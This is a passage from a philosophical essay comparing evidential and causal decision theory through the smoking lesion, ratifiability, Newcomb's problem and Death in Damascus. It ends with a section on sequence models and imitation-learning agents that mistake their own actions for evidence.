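| | Lesion | No lesion | Credence in lesion, given the act | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −90 | 10 | 0.8 | −70 |
| Abstain | −100 | 0 | 0.2 | −20 |

The evidential rule recommends abstaining, by a margin of 50. But whether or not the agent has the lesion, it is better off by 10 if it smokes. The causal rule, which uses the same credence in the lesion for both acts, therefore recommends smoking. An agent that abstains gives up a pleasure and gains only a more optimistic belief about its own health. The student who revises only because revision is a sign of having learned the material last year makes the same kind of trade.

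The objection is to using the −70 and −20 to decide whether to smoke. They are sound as measures of news, since the agent would be right to feel worse on learning that it is going to smoke, and an insurer would be right to raise the agent's premium.

A correlation can also hide a real benefit. Stalnaker points out that the dependence between an act and a state may have a causal part and a non-causal part, which can reinforce each other or cancel out. Suppose that studying raises any student's chance of passing by 0.3, from 0.6 to 0.9 if she is well prepared and from 0.2 to 0.5 if she is not. Suppose also that 20% of students who study were well prepared beforehand, compared with 95% of those who skip. The chance of passing is then 0.58 in both groups. For a student who doesn't know how well prepared she is and relies on these figures, studying scores −1.2 and skipping scores 0.8. Under the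 evidential rule she should go to the festival, although the extra 0.3 is worth 3 to her and the effort of studying lowers the value of her outcome by only 2.

### Knowing about the urge already

Most students have some idea of how well prepared they are, and the problem disappears once they take this into account. A student who knows she is badly prepared has a 0.5 chance of passing if she studies and 0.2 if she skips, so studying scores −2 and skipping −3. The first reply to the smoking case works the same way. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge, a smoker can notice the urge before deciding.

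Suppose that once the agent notices the urge, its credence in having the lesion is 0.9 whether or not it smokes. Smoking then scores 10 − 90 = −80 and abstaining scores −90. The agent has already learned the bad news from the urge, and abstaining wouldn't make the lesion any less likely. An agent without the urge can reason similarly.

| | Credence in lesion | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge | 0.9 | −80 | −90 |
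| No urge | 0.1 | 0 | −10 |

These figures fit the original ones if seven in eight smokers have the urge and one in eight abstainers does. Smoking is then better by 10 both for people with the urge and for people without it, but it looks worse by 50 to someone who doesn't know whether they have the urge.

Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after a thought experiment in which the agent feels a tickle in a little finger exactly when some hidden state obtains. Such a convenient sign may not exist in every case. Eells (1982) argued in *Rational Decision and Causality* that rational agents always have a substitute, which later writers named the metatickle. It is a proposition T that describes the agent's own beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument, where C is the common cause (here the lesion) and A is the act:

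1. A common cause can influence what a rational agent does only by influencing the agent's beliefs and desires.
2. So among agents with the same beliefs and desires, those with the cause are no more likely to perform the act: P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).
3. Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so the act is no evidence of the cause once the agent knows T: P(C | A and T) = P(C | T).
4. The act is evidence of cancer only through the cause, so it is no longer evidence of cancer either.

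The evidential rule then agrees with the causal one, and no change to the rule is necessary.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. A lesion might make people calculate carelessly or give in to temptation against their own judgement, and then the act would reveal something that the agent's beliefs and desires do not. Eells replied that a rational agent will regard any such influence as too small to matter, because training and other causes of its rationality will overwhelm it. In the smoking example, the influence is small enough for smoking to score higher than abstaining only if the difference between the two conditional credences is below 0.1. If an agent with the urge still had credences of 0.95 and 0.8, smoking would score −85 and abstaining −80.

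David Lewis objected in 1981 to the assumption of self-knowledge. He granted that a fully rational agent would not face the problem if full rationality includes knowing one's own mind. But he wanted decision theory to apply to people who lack that knowledge too. If the smoker can't detect the urge, the scores go back to −70 and −20, and the evidential rule again recommends giving up a harmless pleasure.

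Demski replies that agents without such insight should still learn about their own behaviour over time, and that this is enough for the defence. An agent that has seen itself smoke on nearly every such occasion learns almost nothing about the lesion when it smokes again. But it must compare smoking with abstaining, which would now be a surprise and could still be a sign that it has no lesion. To learn otherwise, the agent would need to have sometimes abstained for reasons unconnected with the lesion, such as a random trial, and then found out about its health. That is possible when a decision recurs and its results arrive quickly, but a smoker may wait decades for one result.

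Demski also doubts the story itself, because if everyone with these values followed the causal rule, they would all smoke, with or without the lesion, and there would be no correlation among them. In the terms of the previous section, the problem is not calibrated for that rule. A smoker who follows the rule could therefore reasonably doubt that statistics about other people apply. This weakens the example as a test of what ideal agents should do, but Lewis's partly self-ignorant agent may have good reason to think itself typical.

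### Judging an act by the decision to perform it

Unlike Eells, who left the evidential rule as it was, Jeffrey changed it. In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, he proposed that agents should choose ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if it would still look best to the agent after a final decision to perform it. Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) calls this change a "conservative revision" of the theory.

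To apply this test to the smoker, suppose that the decision is as much evidence about the lesion as the act was. The agent imagines having decided on one act and then compares both acts using the credences it would have after that decision.

| Final decision | Credence in lesion | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| To smoke | 0.8 | −70 | −80 |
| To abstain | 0.2 | −10 | −20 |

The agent would prefer smoking whichever act it had decided on. Even after deciding to abstain, it would be fairly confident of its health and would wish it were smoking. Only smoking is ratifiable, so the revised rule gives the answer that opponents of the evidential rule want.

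Skyrms gives a precise definition. Let K₁, …, Kₙ be states that the acts do not influence and that, together with the acts, determine the results. The expected utility of act B on the supposition of act A is

U(B | A) = Σ P(Kᵢ | A) · U(B and Kᵢ),

and A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B. Skyrms proves that the pursuit of a ratifiable act can't lead an agent astray, in one limited sense. Suppose the agent's conditional credences change smoothly while it deliberates, and the act it finally chooses stays ratifiable for some period up to the moment of choice. That act then has the highest expected utility by Savage's formula at that moment.

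Skyrms's main criticism is that the definition of ratifiability needs the Ks, a list of states outside the agent's influence. Jeffrey wanted to handle these cases without causal concepts, but such a list is just what Savage's theory requires. Savage's framework can't express ratifiability because it has no credences conditional on acts, and Jeffrey's can express it only if we add Savage's distinction between acts and states. Anyone who has that distinction can apply Savage's formula directly, which is simpler.

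Ratifiability may also permit too much or too little. In one of Skyrms's examples, a Nice Demon predicts the agent's choice and, if it is right, rewards the agent with 1 for the first act or 2 for the second. The agent is certain that the demon will be right and 90% confident that it has predicted the first act. Both acts are ratifiable. Jeffrey's formula gives them expected utilities of 1 and 2, while Savage's gives 0.9 and 0.2, so the formulas rank the acts differently and ratifiability doesn't settle which to follow. A Mean Demon instead punishes the agent for doing what it predicted, with a loss of 50 for the first act and 100 for the second. Neither act is then ratifiable, because deciding on either makes the other look better. Skyrms suggests that an agent who foresees this may as well ignore ratifiability and choose the act with the highest current expected utility.

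The test also has difficulty with the gap between deciding and acting. It asks the agent to suppose that it has decided to abstain and then smokes. If the lesion also affects which people fail to carry out their decisions, the act is still a sign of the lesion even when the agent knows what it has decided. Bas van Fraassen raised a case of this kind, which Jeffrey reported in the 1983 edition. In it, one of two prisoners is a clone of the other, so even their failures to carry out a decision may match.

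### Whether the smoker has anything to decide

Jeffrey later gave up on ratifiability, writing that it had "proved to break down in certain cases". He came to doubt that these cases are decisions at all.

His argument starts from how much the agent is supposed to know. In an ordinary decision, only the agent's credences in states given acts stay fixed, and its credences in acts given states are free to change. But a full description of the lesion case supplies both kinds. If 80% of people with the lesion smoke, and the agent takes this figure as its own credence, then

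P(smoke) / P(abstain) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 1.

The agent must therefore give itself a 50% chance of smoking. If it becomes more confident than that, at least one of the figures in the story has to change.

Jeffrey uses a detailed version of Fisher's hypothesis to illustrate what does stay fixed. A smoker with the bad form of the gene has a 0.9 chance of continuing to smoke and a 0.2 chance of cancer. With the good form, the chances are 0.5 and 0.01. The smoker is 30% confident of having the bad form, so the probability of cancer is about 0.093 if they continue and 0.025 if they quit. With Jeffrey's values, quitting scores higher by 1.8. But if the smoker learned which form they had, continuing would score higher, by 4.2 with the bad form and 4.96 with the good one.

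Jeffrey accepts that continuing is the wiser course for someone who believes all this. But he thinks such a person's genes have already committed them to odds of 9:1 or 1:1, and that they are trying to find out how their mind is made up, not to make it up. He adds that anyone who has "quit" several times will recognise the situation. He compares these problems to M. C. Escher's drawing of a staircase that climbs forever and returns to its starting point, where each step looks possible but the whole is not.

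Joyce (2006), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, finds Jeffrey's worries about ratifiability uncompelling, but argues that sound arguments from ratifiability already presuppose the causal rule. He also thinks Jeffrey was wrong to conclude that the agent has no free choice. The agent's beliefs about its own decisions are self-fulfilling, so it can create evidence that outweighs the earlier correlations.

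Joyce's reply seems right about most smokers. A figure of 80% or 90% describes a group, so each member's odds may still depend on what they conclude about smoking. Someone who would stop if they judged it best still has a decision to make, even if most people like them keep smoking. Jeffrey's diagnosis fits better where the gene controls behaviour regardless of what the person thinks. The evidential rule does no harm there, because its advice has no effect.

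### Newcomb's problem

The tickle defence, ratifiability and Jeffrey's later view all try to show that Jeffrey's theory need not recommend abstaining. In another case, Newcomb's problem, many of the theory's supporters accept the evidential answer. Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. The preface to the 2016 edition of Eells's book describes it as a conflict between Jeffrey's theory, which most philosophers then knew, and the principle of dominance.

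An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. It may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted the agent would take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about each kind of choice, and the agent values money in proportion to its amount.

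| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

The evidential rule recommends taking one box, while the causal rule recommends taking both because the contents are already settled and the second box adds $1,000 in either case. The evidential recommendation would be the same with a much less accurate predictor. Jeffrey notes that taking one box scores higher as long as the probability of finding the million is more than 0.001 greater for someone who takes one box than for someone who takes both. A predictor that is right just over 50.05% of the time meets this condition.

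Khan cites Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) as a defence of the evidential answer. Defenders like Ahmed accept that taking one box does not cause the million to be there, but deny that causation matters to rational choice. Their best-known argument, usually called "Why ain'cha rich?", is that people who take one box will average $990,000, while people who take both will average $11,000. *Newcomb University*, a dialogue about the causal rule, quotes Ahmed's later remark that "so too will one-boxing enrich us, and two boxing will certainly not".

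Causal theorists reply that the two groups did not have the same opportunities. Almost everyone who took both boxes faced an empty opaque box, so the most they could have got was $1,000. Almost everyone who took one box could have got $1,001,000 by taking both. On this view, people who take one box average more because the predictor rewards a disposition to choose badly.

The argument from averages also applies to smoking. Smokers average −70 and abstainers −20, so anyone who relies on the argument in Newcomb's problem must explain why people should not give up harmless smoking to join the luckier group. The tickle defence may explain this. A smoker can notice the urge before choosing, and the choice may then add no evidence about their health. In Newcomb's problem, a good enough predictor could foresee the agent's whole train of thought, including its response to any feeling it notices,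 so no earlier sign would contain all the information in the choice. An evidentialist can therefore recommend both smoking and taking one box, though this depends on what agents in each case know about themselves.

*Two-boxing is irrational* defends taking one box by considering what an undecided agent can reasonably say. Since the agent is nearly certain of getting only $1,000 if it takes both boxes, it has good reason to assert "If I were to take both, I would get only $1,000." It has no reason to assert that it would get $1,001,000 by taking both. It can therefore say that it would get more by taking one box, even though it knows it will leave $1,000 behind if it does.

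Each of these statements is true on some way of imagining the alternative. In the first, the prediction varies with the choice, while in the remark about leaving $1,000 behind, the contents of the box stay fixed. Stalnaker's letter suggests how a two-boxer would respond. Someone who has taken both boxes should bet that the opaque box is empty, and if they had taken only the opaque box, they should have bet that it was full. Choosing differently would have changed the fair odds but not what was in the box. The two sides disagree about which comparison should guide the choice, and ordinary language does not settle it.

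### Deliberating until the correlation disappears

Eells and Jeffrey both said that an agent at the end of deliberation knows its own mind, so it no longer learns anything from its act. Neither explained in detail how the agent reaches that state. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, examines whether the agent would reach it, starting with a model by Skyrms.

In that model, an agent facing Newcomb's problem becomes steadily more confident that it will do whichever act currently has the higher desirability. Let *d* be the probability of the million given one box minus its probability given both. The desirability of one box exceeds that of both by

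1,000,000*d* − 1,000.

Skyrms assumes that *d* shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act, since by then it knows its own attitudes. An agent that starts undecided, with *d* at 0.98, leans towards one box. As it grows more confident, *d* falls, and when *d* reaches 0.001 the two acts are equally desirable and deliberation stops. If *d* were 3.92*x*(1 − *x*), for example, where *x* is the agent's credence that it will take both boxes, deliberation would stop with *x* at about one in 4,000. The agent ends up nearly certain of taking one box, with a slight doubt it can't remove. Only an agent that was almost certain from the start that it would take both boxes will end up taking both.

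Eells responded with a model in which agents also feel some urgency to act and so move on from states of indecision. Huttegger objects that this adds something to the evidential theory, because whether people rush or procrastinate is not part of their preferences about outcomes. His model instead assumes that *d* shrinks as deliberation proceeds, whether or not the agent is close to certainty about its act. A tie between the acts is no reason to stop deliberating, since the agent may still have more to learn about its own attitudes. As it continues, *d* falls below 0.001 and taking both boxes becomes the more desirable act, so the agent takes both boxes from any starting point.

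This makes the metatickle argument more exact, but the model assumes that thinking removes the correlation, which is most of what a critic would dispute. Huttegger acknowledges that some correlation will remain if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent can discover by reflection. He concludes that the two rules conflict only when agents expect not to be fully effective as agents. Someone who believes a predictor is 99% accurate has some reason to think they are in that position.

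Khan applies Huttegger's model to the earlier example of the man who tries to avoid Death, known as Death in Damascus. In Khan's version, the traveller is a woman who can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10, death 0, and fleeing costs 1. Let *s* be her credence that Death will be in Aleppo if she stays, and *f* her credence that Death will be there if she flees. Then

U(stay) = 10*s* and U(flee) = 9 − 10*f*,

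so the two acts are equally good when *s* + *f* = 0.9.

If Death is right 99% of the time, *s* is 0.01 and *f* is 0.99. Staying scores 0.1 and fleeing −0.9, so the evidential rule recommends staying. If reflection then removes the correlation by moving *s* and *f* towards each other at the same rate, which Khan considers the most plausible way, both end at 0.5, where staying scores 5 and fleeing 4. The sum of *s* and *f* is unchanged, and so is the advantage of staying. If *f* had started at 0.79, the sum would have been 0.8, and she would have preferred to flee both before and after reflecting. On this version of the model, reflection changes the scores but never which act she prefers.

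In Death in Damascus, the causal rule gives no stable preference for either act, and its more sophisticated versions recommend fleeing with a probability of 0.474. Khan shows that an evidential agent could reach the same probability only if reflection followed a very particular path at a very particular speed. The path and speed don't matter in Newcomb's problem, because the acts are equally good when the *difference* between the conditional credences is 0.001, and any process that removes the correlation must take the difference below that. In Death in Damascus, whether the acts are equally good depends on the *sum* of the conditional credences, which such a process can leave unchanged.

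So knowing one's own mind doesn't make the two rules agree in general. Whether their disagreement counts against the evidential rule depends on one's view of Death in Damascus, a case philosophers more often use against the causal rule. An evidentialist can be content with the definite answer her rule gives. Death will probably find her wherever she goes, so she may as well save the cost of the journey.

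### Whether the fault lies in the algebra

The smoking case is an objection to the evidential decision rule, and defenders of the causal rule don't dispute the credences in it. Huttegger observes that evidential and causal decision theory both allow probabilities for acts and for states given acts, and differ only in how they evaluate the acts. Jeffrey's algebra contains the proposition "I have the lesion" as well as the act of smoking, so an agent can apply the causal rule within it by using P(lesion) in place of P(lesion | smoke). The agent can also keep the conditional credences for other purposes, such as deciding how much to pay for insurance after lighting a cigarette.

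Taking acts out of the algebra doesn't prevent the mistake either. In Fishburn's model, which has a separate probability function for each act, someone could set the probability of the lesion to 0.8 for smoking and 0.2 for abstaining, and the scores would again be −70 and −20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes evidential and causal decision theory as two answers to the question of what a probability means when it is conditional on supposing that the agent chooses an act. Fishburn's model leaves that question open. Savage's framework excludes the evidential answer, but only if the modeller chooses columns that the acts don't affect.

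The objection does show that credences and desirabilities leave out the direction of causation. In a second story, smoking causes the lesion, but the credences for every combination of smoking, lesion and cancer can be exactly the same as in the original, and so can the values. The agent should abstain in this story but, if the objection is right, should smoke in the original. No rule that uses only these credences and values can give different advice in the two cases. A supporter of the causal rule who adopts Jeffrey's algebra must therefore add something to it, such as a list of the propositions that the agent's acts do not influence.

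Jeffrey hoped to find the missing information in how credences change. When an agent regards smoking as a cause of the lesion, its credence in the lesion given smoking should stay at 0.8 as it becomes more or less confident that it will smoke. When it regards the lesion as the cause, its credence in smoking given the lesion should stay fixed. Suppose the agent's credence that it will smoke rises from 0.5 to 0.74. If it regards smoking as the cause, P(lesion | smoke) is still 0.8. If it regards the lesion as the cause, it must have become 90% confident that it has the lesion, so P(lesion | smoke) rises to about 0.97 and P(lesion | abstain) to about 0.69.

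This test distinguishes the two stories without using the word "cause", but it is better suited to an agent that is waiting to find out what it will do than to one that is choosing. An agent that decides to smoke becomes certain that it will, so its credence in smoking given the lesion must also be 1. The test requires that credence to stay at 0.8, but it can't, even though the agent still believes that the lesion is the cause and that smoking is harmless.

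## Conditioning on an act or intervening on it, in decision theory and in AI systems

Credences and values alone don't specify the direction of causation, so most defenders of the causal rule keep acts in Jeffrey's algebra and add the agent's opinions about what its acts would cause. AI systems that learn by prediction face the same problem, because what usually follows an action may not be caused by it.

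### Weighting causal hypotheses

David Lewis's 1981 version of the causal rule uses *dependency hypotheses*. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, describes these as complete accounts of how the things an agent cares about might depend on its acts. Exactly one of them is true, and the agent has no influence over which. If the hypotheses are K₁, …, Kₙ, the causal expected utility of an act A is

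V(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) · U(A and Kᵢ),

where U is Jeffrey's desirability. Skyrms's version has the same form, with factors outside the agent's influence as the Ks. Jeffrey's formula, applied to the same partition, would use P(K | A) instead of P(K).

In the smoking example the Ks are "lesion" and "no lesion". If the agent's credence in the lesion is 0.5, then

V(smoke) = 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40

V(abstain) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50.

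The evidential rule gave −70 and −20. Under the causal rule smoking is better by 10, which is what the pleasure is worth.

The formula looks like Savage's, with the Ks as states. But here the act is a proposition too, and the Ks don't have to be probabilistically independent of the acts. The agent still has a credence of 0.8 in the lesion given that it smokes. The Ks do have to be causally independent of the acts. The agent has to supply the claim that smoking has no effect on whether it has the lesion, and it can get such claims wrong. If the student with the exam treats "pass" and "fail" as her Ks, with a credence of 0.6 in passing, the causal formula favors the festival by 1 to −1, just as Savage's did. She has to use states such as "pass only if she studies" instead.

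P(K) can also depend on the agent's act credences. For the smoker,

P(lesion) = 0.8 · P(smoke) + 0.2 · P(abstain),

so the figure of 0.5 assumes that the agent is equally likely to smoke or abstain. If it becomes 90% confident that it will smoke, its credence in the lesion rises to 0.74 and the scores fall to −64 and −74. Smoking is still better by 10, because it is better by 10 under each hypothesis.

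In other cases the dependence on act credences changes the advice. One is the case of the traveller who can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, where Death predicts her choice with 99% accuracy. If she is sure that she will stay, staying scores 0.1 and fleeing 8.9. If she is sure that she will flee, staying scores 9.9 and fleeing −0.9. In Jeffrey's formula the credence in the act cancels, but here it determines which act looks better. A causal theorist who uses the formula behind these scores therefore needs act credences more than an evidential theorist does.

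### Imaging

A related approach changes the credences instead of choosing a special partition. Conditioning on smoking discards the cases in which the agent abstains and scales up the credence in the rest. *Imaging*, which Lewis introduced in 1976, instead moves the credence in each abstaining case to the most similar case in which the agent smokes. For the causal rule, the most similar case must keep everything the act does not affect the same, so the credence in abstaining with the lesion moves to smoking with the lesion.

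| | Credence now | Conditioned on smoking | Imaged on smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke, lesion | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Smoke, no lesion | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Abstain, lesion | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstain, no lesion | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Imaging lets the student keep "pass" and "fail" as her columns. She started with a credence of 0.45 in studying and passing, 0.05 in studying and failing, 0.15 in skipping and passing, and 0.35 in skipping and failing. Of that 0.35, 0.3 belongs to cases where she would have passed if she had studied. Imaging on studying moves this 0.3 and the 0.15 to "study and pass", and the remaining 0.05 to "study and fail". Her credence in passing becomes 0.9, and studying scores 2.

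Sometimes there may be no fact about what would have happened. If the student had studied, the examiner would have tossed a coin, but there may be no fact about how it would have landed. Imaging can then divide the credence among several equally similar cases. Lewis's imaging also gives a value to an act the agent is certain not to perform. If an agent is sure it will take a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill, conditioning gives it no desirability for taking the $10. Imaging moves its credence to a case in which it takes the $10 and has $10, so it can see that taking the $5 is a mistake.

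### Joyce's general form

According to Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), the evidential and causal rules are both instances of a more general conditional theory. The general theory uses a *supposition function*, P(X ‖ A), which gives the agent's credence in X on the supposition that A is true. It must meet three conditions:

- for each A, the credences P(X ‖ A) obey the laws of probability;
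- P(A ‖ A) = 1; and
- P(X ‖ A) is at least as great as P(A and X).

By the last condition, supposing that the agent smokes cannot lower its credence in a case where it smokes already. "Smoke, lesion" starts at 0.4 in the table, and both conditioning and imaging raise it. The value of X on the supposition that A is Jeffrey's average with the new credences:

U(X ‖ A) = Σ u(*w*) · P(*w* and X ‖ A) / P(X ‖ A),

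where the sum runs over possible worlds *w*. The agent should choose an act for which U(A ‖ A) is highest. If supposing means conditioning, this is the evidential rule, and if it means imaging, it is the causal rule.

Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, concludes that "all value is news value viewed from some epistemic perspective". On this view, the smoker's −40 is also a news value. It measures how welcome the situation would be to someone who supposes that they smoke without changing their opinion about the lesion.

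Joyce's main argument is that any reasonable theory must give an act the same value however finely or coarsely the agent divides up the possibilities. Savage's formula does this reliably only if the outcomes settle everything the agent cares about, which they rarely do in the decisions people face. The usual causal formula needs the right Ks, a requirement that Lewis accepted but Joyce does not. He holds that a theory of conditional value gives the same answer on every partition only if it has the form of Jeffrey's equation. Causal theorists therefore need Jeffrey's account of value even though they reject his rule for choosing.

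The same paper defends Jeffrey against the complaint that preferences do not determine a unique probability function. Joyce imagines a Buddhist who has lost all desire. This person could still think some events unlikely and treat some things as evidence for others, so there must be more to belief than preferences. To get a unique function, Joyce adds conditions on the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely, and two more that connect these judgements to the agent's preferences.

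This is a good case for keeping Jeffrey's framework, and a causal theorist can accept all of it. It doesn't help anyone choose between the two kinds of supposition. In the same paper Joyce says that a reasonable rule must take causal beliefs into account, and that conditional probabilities cannot capture those beliefs unless the propositions involved have causal content. He states both claims as his view but doesn't argue for them there.

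### Where the causal information comes from

Imaging depends on which worlds count as similar, and credences over smoking, lesions and cancer do not determine that. Someone who shares Herrmann's wish to keep anything an agent does not believe out of its model might object that this similarity relation is extra structure. The agent could reply that it believes smoking has no effect on the lesion. But adding that belief to the algebra as a proposition is not enough, because Jeffrey's formula would treat it like any other. The theory also has to specify how such beliefs shape the supposition.

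Causal models provide one way to do this. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the smoking case as a set of equations. Background factors determine whether someone has the lesion. The lesion and other factors determine whether they smoke. The lesion, smoking and further factors determine whether they get cancer, and smoking and cancer affect utility. To suppose that someone smokes, one deletes the equation for smoking and sets smoking to "smokes" in the others. The equation for the lesion is unchanged, so the supposition cannot change who has it.

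Sjölander cites a warning from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this method, that judgements about counterfactuals are hard to check for completeness and consistency unless they come from a model of the underlying process. Sjölander's version also separates the agent's model from the population it describes. Evidential and causal agents each calculate with their own model, and either can be wrong about the facts. The equations still contain information that the credences do not.

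*Subjective Causality* (2024) proves that a causal model can be derived from an agent's preferences, as Savage's probabilities were supposed to be, if the agent's preferences among interventions satisfy certain axioms. The agent then acts as if guided by a causal model, a probability function and a utility function, and with one more axiom the causal model is unique. Those who accept Savage's way of deriving credences can hardly reject causal beliefs as less respectable. But the agent may have to rank interventions it can't carry out, such as giving itself the lesion, so Jeffrey's objection to imaginary gambles applies here too.

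### Agents that make a series of choices

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study an agent that alternates between taking actions and receiving *percepts*, the observations and rewards that come back from its environment. The environment has a hidden state *s*, which may contain facts about the agent that it cannot see. For a single action *a* and percept *e*, the agent's model is

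P(*s*, *a*, *e*) = P(*s*) · P(*a* | *s*) · P(*e* | *s*, *a*).

The factor P(*a* | *s*) makes the action an ordinary event with its own causes. An evidential agent conditions on the action and so uses P(*s* | *a*). A causal agent intervenes, which Pearl writes as do(*a*). This removes the factor P(*a* | *s*) and leaves P(*s*) unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a parasite makes people want to pet kittens. This is the smoking case with values a tenth as large.

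An evidential agent with several choices to make can condition on its next action alone or on its whole plan. Everitt and colleagues therefore define an action-evidential and a policy-evidential agent. They define only one causal agent because, as they prove, intervening on later actions provides no evidence about the next percept.

In one example, an agent facing Newcomb's problem may first look inside the opaque box at no cost. The predictor is 99% accurate, and the agent starts with a credence of 0.5 that the box is full.

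| Plan | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

Both evidential agents refuse to look because once they knew what was in the box, their choice would no longer be evidence about it, and they would take both. The policy-evidential agent gives "look, take one box" the top score, but knows it would not carry out that plan. The causal agent doesn't care whether it looks, since it will take both boxes anyway.

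The causal agent also behaves oddly, because it will pay to commit itself to a choice that the evidential agents would make anyway. Suppose that before the prediction it can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. It signs, because the contract will cause it to take only the opaque box and so cause the predictor to fill that box.

Another example separates the two evidential agents. An agent with a 50% chance of having the parasite can pay 4 for a doctor who will cure it. If it doesn't pay, it may later meet a kitten. The policy-evidential agent plans not to pet the kitten and treats this plan as a sign of health, so it scores going untreated at −3.5 and avoids the doctor. The action-evidential agent scores going untreated at −4.3 and pays. However, the −3.5 depends on a second choice that the model includes even when it affects nothing. An infected agent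 usually falls ill without meeting a kitten and then still makes this choice. Conditioning on the plan also conditions on the idle choice, which halves the weight of those histories. Without the idle choice, going untreated would score −5.1 and both agents would see the doctor.

The most important result for Jeffrey's framework is that the causal agent's choice can depend on what the modeller includes in the hidden state. Suppose the modeller removes the parasite from the hidden state and gives illness a probability of 0.8 after petting and 0.2 after not petting. The probability of each percept given each action stays the same, so the evidential agents behave as before. The causal agent now refuses to pet the kitten, because its model no longer contains a common cause. Everitt and colleagues leave open how a modeller should decide what belongs in the hidden state. They also have to give every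 action a positive probability, as Jeffrey does, because otherwise the evidential agents could not condition on it.

### Sequence models that take their own outputs as evidence

A sequence model, such as a language model, learns to predict each item in a sequence from the items before it. If the sequences record what an expert did and what happened next, the model can be used to choose actions by predicting the expert's. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows why this can fail.

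Their simplest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model that sees only the expert's choices and their results will learn that the expert opens each box half the time and always wins. These are correct predictions. But when the model takes over, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then conditions on its choice as it would on the expert's, it becomes certain that it has picked the prize, whichever box it chose. Its real chance is one half. Treating the choice as an intervention gives the right answer:

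P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

The error can grow over a series of choices. Ortega and colleagues consider a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which is best but is a little erratic, choosing it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model starts with a credence of 0.2 in each arm being the best, tries arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as an expert's, its credence that arm 3 is the best *rises* to

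(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33.

If it treats the choice as an intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out and the credence falls to 0.08. In the paper's sample runs of twenty rounds, the model that conditioned on its own choices settled on a wrong arm in two runs out of three. The model that intervened tried more arms and ended up mostly choosing the best one in all three runs.

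To train a model to do this, they propose *counterfactual teaching*. The model predicts the expert's next action and then takes its own. The expert then reveals what they would have done at that point, and the training penalises the model more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. The model still learns about observations from what actually happens. This method needs an expert who can respond to situations the model has created. Recordings cannot provide that, and the authors left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

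*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) offers a partial solution. The imitator first explores on its own and learns to infer the hidden fact from what it observes. It then uses this ability to interpret the recordings of the expert.

An agent can avoid such delusions whether or not its actions have probabilities. In control engineering, as Ortega and colleagues note, actions normally serve only as labels that select a probability distribution. This is Fishburn's model, and the delusion cannot arise in it because choosing a label is not evidence of anything. An agent with Jeffrey's framework can avoid the delusion by distinguishing the proposition "The expert opens box 1" from "I open box 1", since only the expert's choice is evidence about the prize. The sequence model goes wrong because it treats them alike. An evidential agent with accurate credences about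 its own uninformed choices would expect to win half the time. The example is therefore a weaker objection to the evidential rule than the smoking lesion, in which the agent's own act is supposed to be a sign of its condition.

*WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, proves that conditioning and intervening give the same predictions if no unrecorded information influences the choice of action. A part of the scene that the robot cannot see therefore makes the predictions differ only if it influenced the actions in the robot's data. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) counts an agent's action as an intervention only if the agent sets a variable independently of that variable's usual causes. A language model that writes to a database can meet this condition. A language model that rephrases a prompt and sends it to the same model does not, because the process it is trying to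 study also produces the rephrasing.

*Do-JEPA* (2026) points out that a planning system must predict what would happen under a different action, but is trained only to predict what happened next in the recorded data. A model can have this problem even when its predictions are good. In the paper's artificial benchmark, the model with the lowest prediction error had no representation of where an action enters the scene.

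Language models are also sensitive to their own past outputs in ways that hidden causes may not explain. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The researchers then inserted errors into the record of the models' earlier answers. More errors made the models less accurate at later steps, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reasoned before answering did not have the problem. This resembles the slot-machine case, but the word list was in full view, so the task had no hidden fact that an output could seem to reveal. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models trained to produce likely text tend to continue an error-filled record with more errors.

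### Predicting actions and percepts together

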